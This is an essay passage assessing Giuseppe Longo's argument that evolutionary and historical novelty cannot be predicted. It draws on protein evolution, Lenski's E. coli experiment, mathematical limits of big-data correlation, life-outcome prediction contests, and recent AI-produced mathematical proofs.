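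*Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Harms and Thornton, 2014) offers stronger evidence that the past matters. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that turns genes on in response to the hormone cortisol. Its ancestor also responded to other hormones, until seven mutations made it specific to cortisol. Five of them changed which hormones it responds to, but they disable the ancestral protein unless the other two are present. Those two have no detectable effect alone, so selection for the new function could not have favoured them in advance.

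To see whether other mutations could have played the same role as the historical two, Harms and Thornton put the five switching mutations into the ancestral protein and added random ones. They tested the resulting variants in yeast cells whose growth depended on a response to cortisol. The roughly 12,500 clones contained about 3,650 distinct variants. The search led to three single mutations and one pair that restored the response about as well as the historical two. All four disrupted the ancestral protein when the switching mutations were absent, so evolution is unlikely to have followed those paths. Harms and Thornton put the frequency of workable alternatives below one in 3,660, or 0.03%. If the variants are treated as a random sample, the result rules out only frequencies above about 0.08% with 95% confidence, but workable alternatives would still be rare.

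Here, as Longo says, a change that had no use at the time determined what could happen later. But the change was present in the protein all along, and its effect has a physical explanation. Such a mutation has to strengthen the parts that the switching mutations weaken, without locking the receptor in its active position.

Harms and Thornton could calculate a frequency because they already knew which function to test for. A biologist watching the ancestral protein would have had no reason to pick that function. Their figure therefore fits Longo's view that we judge rarity after the event. It does rule out the general claim that rare events in biology have no probabilities, but not the narrower claim that novelties nobody can describe yet have none.

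### Replaying evolution from the freezer

One example that Longo's article does not use is the experiment Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. The bacteria live on a little glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to consume citrate with oxygen present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years it was still the only one.

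Either the mutation was extremely rare, or it depended on earlier mutations. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could thaw bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. They reported in 2008 that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced citrate users significantly more often, so some mutation had made citrate use more likely to evolve by about generation 20,000. A thawed cell carries its past only in what it contains, and that was evidently enough to cause the difference.

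Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much this shows about contingency. Their group had earlier isolated 46 citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, by selecting for the ability directly. How rare the step is therefore depends on the conditions. Biologists could also have named it as a possibility beforehand, since *E. coli* already takes up citrate when there is no oxygen.

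### How far evolution repeats itself

*Evolution* (2010), whose subtitle calls evolution predictable "like any other science", collects cases in which separate lineages arrived at the same solution. For example, many bacteria swim with a rotating tail, and such a tail evolved independently in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. These cases show that the range of workable forms is narrower than a list of sequences would suggest. But biologists recognise convergence by comparing two existing forms, and someone who had seen neither tail would have had no basis for predicting either.

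Evolution can repeat itself and still depend on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) finds that separate populations evolved in strikingly similar ways, and that many mutations helped only after particular others had occurred. A virus experiment is more of a problem for Longo, who takes phenotypes as his observables. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that history affected which genotypes evolved but not which phenotypes. Similarly, Karkare and colleagues found that bacteria without the usual mutation ended up as fit as those that had it.

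Influenza forecasters work with variants that mostly exist already and look only months ahead. In 2025 Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues published VaxSeer, a model that helps to choose vaccine strains. In tests on ten past years, the strains it picked tended to match the circulating viruses better than the officially recommended ones did. Still, the useful range of a forecast can be short. The World Health Organization chose the strains for the northern winter in February 2025, and from about August a new branch of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, spread quickly and matched the vaccine poorly. Influenza forecasters also know which protein to watch and what counts as success, whereas Longo's claim concerns the list of phenotypes a million years from now, which he says only fools would claim to predict.

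## What this means for forecasting from data and for predictive algorithms

Longo holds that his argument applies with even greater force to human history, because memory and action combine more creatively in people than in other living things. In the paper's abstract, he says only that the analysis "may" extend this far. That caution is sensible, because historians have archives and so often know what a law or a tool was originally for, whereas a palaeontologist has to guess what a feather was for. People also deliberately make the future more predictable, with contracts and timetables. The point about new goods and new uses carries over best to human history.

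Longo reserves his harshest criticism for equilibrium models in economics, in which prices settle where supply matches demand, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. He calls these theories "totally unsuitable" and complains that they are still used to run the economy. Longo (2019), in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation*, traces them to Léon Walras, who borrowed the mathematics of physical equilibrium in 1874. He also objects on political grounds that if the economy follows a single best path, citizens have nothing left to debate. These objections don't depend on the set of possibilities changing. Even if nobody ever invented anything, an equilibrium model could fail because prices never settled.

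### Correlations in place of theories

The 2018 article does not discuss algorithms that learn from data, but Longo had discussed them in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), written with the computer scientist Cristian Calude. They were replying to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, who wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". In Anderson's view, a computer that finds correlations in a big enough database can predict what will happen without anyone knowing why.

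Calude and Longo accept that correlations can be useful. They mention Chinese doctors who noticed in the tenth century that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe illness, long before anyone understood microbes. But they give two mathematical arguments against the idea that science can stop at correlations.

Forecasting from past patterns requires something like the present to have happened before. Poincaré proved that a large class of deterministic systems, including chaotic ones, return again and again to the neighbourhood of almost any earlier state. But in 1947 Mark Kac showed that the average wait is one divided by the probability of that neighbourhood. Suppose one urn holds 100 numbered balls and a second urn is empty. Every second, someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random and moves that ball to the other urn. Each ball can be in either urn, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements,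 all equally likely in the long run, and the average wait for all the balls to return to the first urn is about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or some 3 × 10¹² times the age of the universe.

But the wait depends on what one records. An observer who ignores the numbers on the balls and only counts how many are in each urn will see 50 in each about once every 13 seconds on average, because about 8% of the arrangements are even splits.

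Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, also use Kac's result to work out how much data a forecaster needs. They consider a forecaster with no theory, who looks through the records for a day like today and predicts that tomorrow will be like the day that followed it. If a match has to be within 5% on each of *D* independent quantities, its probability is roughly 0.05 to the power *D*. The forecaster therefore needs about 8,000 days of records, or 22 years, for three quantities, and about 10¹³ days, or twice the age of the universe, for ten. This explains why the method works for tides, which are chaotic but depend on few quantities, and fails for the weather.

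Hosni and Vulpiani add that weather forecasting needed a theory that left out irrelevant detail. Lewis Fry Richardson's original equations were correct but also described fast waves that have no bearing on the weather. Forecasts became practical only after John von Neumann and Jule Charney found equations that excluded those waves.

Machine learning has since weakened this example. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model that learned from 39 years of weather data and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. GraphCast learns how conditions in one place affect conditions nearby. Every day on record supplies many examples of that, so the model doesn't need to find a past day that matches today all over the globe. Hosni and Vulpiani's calculation is correct for the method they describe, but it doesn't apply to every method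 that learns from data. Theory still played a part, because meteorologists had produced the 39 years of data by combining observations with a physical model. Hosni now expects science to be driven by data and AI for the foreseeable future (Hosni and Landes 2025).

### Patterns that have to appear

The other argument concerns patterns that appear in any large enough set of data, whatever the data describe. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal spacing. If we add a 0, there are 0s in positions 1, 5 and 9, and if we add a 1, there are 1s in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 nine-digit strings of 0s and 1s contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and to patterns of any length, provided the string is long enough. If the digits recorded whether sales rose or fell each month, an analyst might mistake such a pattern for a law.

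Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations. Among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ann, one of the six, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or the three are all strangers to one another. If she is a stranger to three, the same reasoning applies with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

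These patterns also appear in coin tosses, so finding one is no evidence about the future. But Calude and Longo go further and conclude that most correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they count a string as random if no much shorter program can produce it. Almost all long strings are random by this definition, because the share of strings of length *n* that a program can shorten by a fraction *a* is less than 2^(−*an*). For strings of 2,048 digits and a saving of 13.6%, which is typical of ordinary compression software, this share is below 10⁻⁸².

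This is true of all possible strings, but real databases are not a random sample of them. If they were, theories would fail as thoroughly as data mining. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses the sky as an example. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, green would be as likely as blue tomorrow. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) proves that no model can learn from typical data of this kind, but adds that real datasets are very different because they can be compressed.

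Calude and Longo show that most possible databases are random, but this doesn't establish that most correlations in an actual database are spurious. *Big Data* (2018) overlooks the difference when it says they proved that the share of correlations that are true falls steeply as data grow.

Real data can still mislead, partly because they have structure. According to *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), chance matches are common between simple series, such as steady trends, and very unlikely between complex ones. Calude and Longo's example of a 0.95 correlation between marriages in Kentucky and drownings from fishing boats uses only a few yearly figures that drift in the same direction.

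An analyst can also count the patterns that a dataset must contain because of its size. Pawliuk and Waddell (2018), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, compared the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes in 1984, counting two members as alike if they differed on no more than a set number of votes. In any group this large, at least 24.8% of trios must be all alike or all unlike. With a limit of five differences, the actual share was 59%. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone can also exceed the minimum. If 80% of pairs were unlike and the pairs fell at random, 52% of trios would be all alike or all unlike. The comparison still shows how to subtract the unavoidable patterns from those found.

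### Testing on data held back

Calude and Longo write that no algorithm can distinguish these unavoidable correlations from the rest. One practical way statisticians reduce the problem is to estimate how strong a correlation chance would produce, given the number of variables searched. For example, if someone compares 1,000 measurements unrelated to an illness with its severity in 50 patients, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.45. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) develops a test of whether a discovery exceeds the maximum correlation expected from chance.

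Analysts can also hold some data back, looking for rules in one part and testing them on the rest. If 1,000 worthless rules each have a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass the first and only two or three will pass a second on fresh cases. This kind of check is routine in machine learning, though Anderson's critics sometimes write as if data miners accepted every pattern they found.

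Longo's 2018 argument suggests that testing a model on held-out data cannot show whether its predictions will hold in the future, because those data also come from the past. A model fitted to data on half of the ground finches on Daphne Major in the drought of 1976–77 would have passed a test on the other half, then failed in the drought of 2004, when smaller beaks had the advantage. Testing on later years can reveal such a change, but only after it has happened.

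The table for the finches would at least have had the right columns, since beak depth and survival mattered in both droughts. Records of early dinosaur feathers would have had no column for flight, however long anyone kept them. In *Big Data and Causation*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch defends the view that enough data of the right kind can reveal causes without further theory about the phenomenon, by showing which conditions make a difference. Galli (2023) disputes this. Even if Pietsch is right, the method can compare only conditions that someone has recorded.

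### Predicting lives

Human lives have been hard to predict even when the data included the right variables. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families were doing when the children were 15. They had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring.

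The best predictions of grades and hardship had squared errors only about 20% smaller than those from predicting the average for every family. For the other four outcomes, the improvement was about 5%. Complex methods did little better than a simple model with four variables.

Lundberg and colleagues followed this up in 2024 with interviews of 40 of the families. They concluded that some of the error comes from having too few cases to learn from, and some from circumstances that the survey did not or could not measure. Larger datasets can help with the first problem. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. It was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

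None of this tests Longo's main claim, because eviction and death were known possibilities that the researchers had defined before anyone made a prediction. The poor results in 2020 show that an outcome defined in advance can be hard to predict. Better results elsewhere are not evidence that anyone can foresee a new kind of outcome.

The same applies to contests between human and AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute scores both on questions about future events. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with an exceptional record, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026. If the trend has held, the best models are now roughly as good as they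 are.

That would be valuable, since many decisions depend on familiar possibilities, such as whether a river will flood. But each question names an outcome and explains how to judge whether it has occurred. A more direct test of Longo's claim would be to have forecasters, human or artificial, list the possible outcomes themselves, and then to check years later what they had left out.

### Acting without a forecast

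In his 2020 essay on epidemics, Longo argues that scientists should not stay silent about what they cannot predict. Darwin's theory does not predict which species will appear, but it helps us understand living things well enough to act. Scientists also decide what to measure. For example, any measure of biodiversity depends on a somewhat arbitrary classification of species, which scientists can revise.

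Longo's main example is the "epidemic of epidemics", a phrase that dates from 1993. Epidemiologists had counted outbreaks of infectious disease since 1950 and warned that they were becoming more frequent. More than 70% of the emerging diseases came from animals. Clearing forests for farms and intensive livestock brings wild animals, farm animals and people together, which lets microbes pass between them. He says nobody could have predicted any one of these diseases, but governments could have acted on the causes.

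This is good advice, but it involves more prediction than Longo admits. Protecting forests to prevent epidemics makes sense only if one expects that clearing them will lead to more epidemics. The forecast is possible because "a new epidemic" is a broad description, like "a species not yet caught" in the Good–Turing estimate. Governments can prepare for one without knowing which virus it will be.

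### Language models and new proofs

In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations* ("The creativity of the living and the emergence of correlations"), Longo (2025) discusses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. If it always chose the most probable word, the same question would always get the same answer, so developers make it choose at random among the most likely words. Longo thinks they do this to create an illusion of creativity. He compares the results to hurricanes, whose shapes are always new and unpredictable but have no history in his sense. He cites the 2018 article when he warns that confusing probability and optimisation with meaning could keep people and machines from producing anything new together.

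A model learns from sentences that people wrote in particular situations, but Longo says the mathematics treats every sentence as a generic point in a network. He therefore expects the output to tend towards the average. He contrasts this with people, who take risks, as a jazz singer does when changing a few notes of a well-known song in front of an audience. His description omits a large part of current training, in which developers reward correct answers, for instance to mathematical problems. This can make a line of reasoning likely even if it was rare or absent in the original texts.

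Longo makes two claims about mathematics that we can check. He says that any new proof requires new concepts and structures, and that a system that only recombines correlations cannot invent them. He also says that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a statement and show that this leads to an absurdity. Following a 2023 paper by Reinhard Oldenburg, he argues that such proofs need longer chains of connections than these models can handle.

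The second claim is false. Some proofs by contradiction are very short. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding one would give a larger one. Language models routinely write proofs like this. Long chains of reasoning are no longer a barrier either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

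The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also undermines the first claim. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. If so, an AI system has done what Longo said only people could do. If he replied that the construction only recombines old ideas, he would have to give up the claim that new proofs always need more than recombination.

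Two distinctions that Longo made in 2019 still hold. He wrote that checking a finished proof, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is "a different matter" from finding one. AI agents have since done that checking, which is not evidence against him. He also wrote that mathematicians rarely set out to prove a formula that someone has already written down. More often they start with a question and have to discover the formula. People had already posed the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis and decided that they mattered, so the proofs do not show that AI can choose which questions are worth asking.

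Machine proofs also do not refute Longo's view that meaning comes from the actions of a living body with needs and emotions. A proof does not show whether a machine without such a body understands what it has proved. His political worry, that people will stop trying to understand things if machines can answer every question, becomes more pressing as the answers improve.

Longo's claim that language models produce no historical novelty is harder to defend. By his own account, evolution makes new things largely by reusing old ones, so working with inherited material cannot be enough to rule out novelty. He can still say that the history belongs to the people who read the proofs. But if mathematicians use the new machine-produced construction on problems it was not made for, it will have become the kind of inherited structure that he says history is made of.
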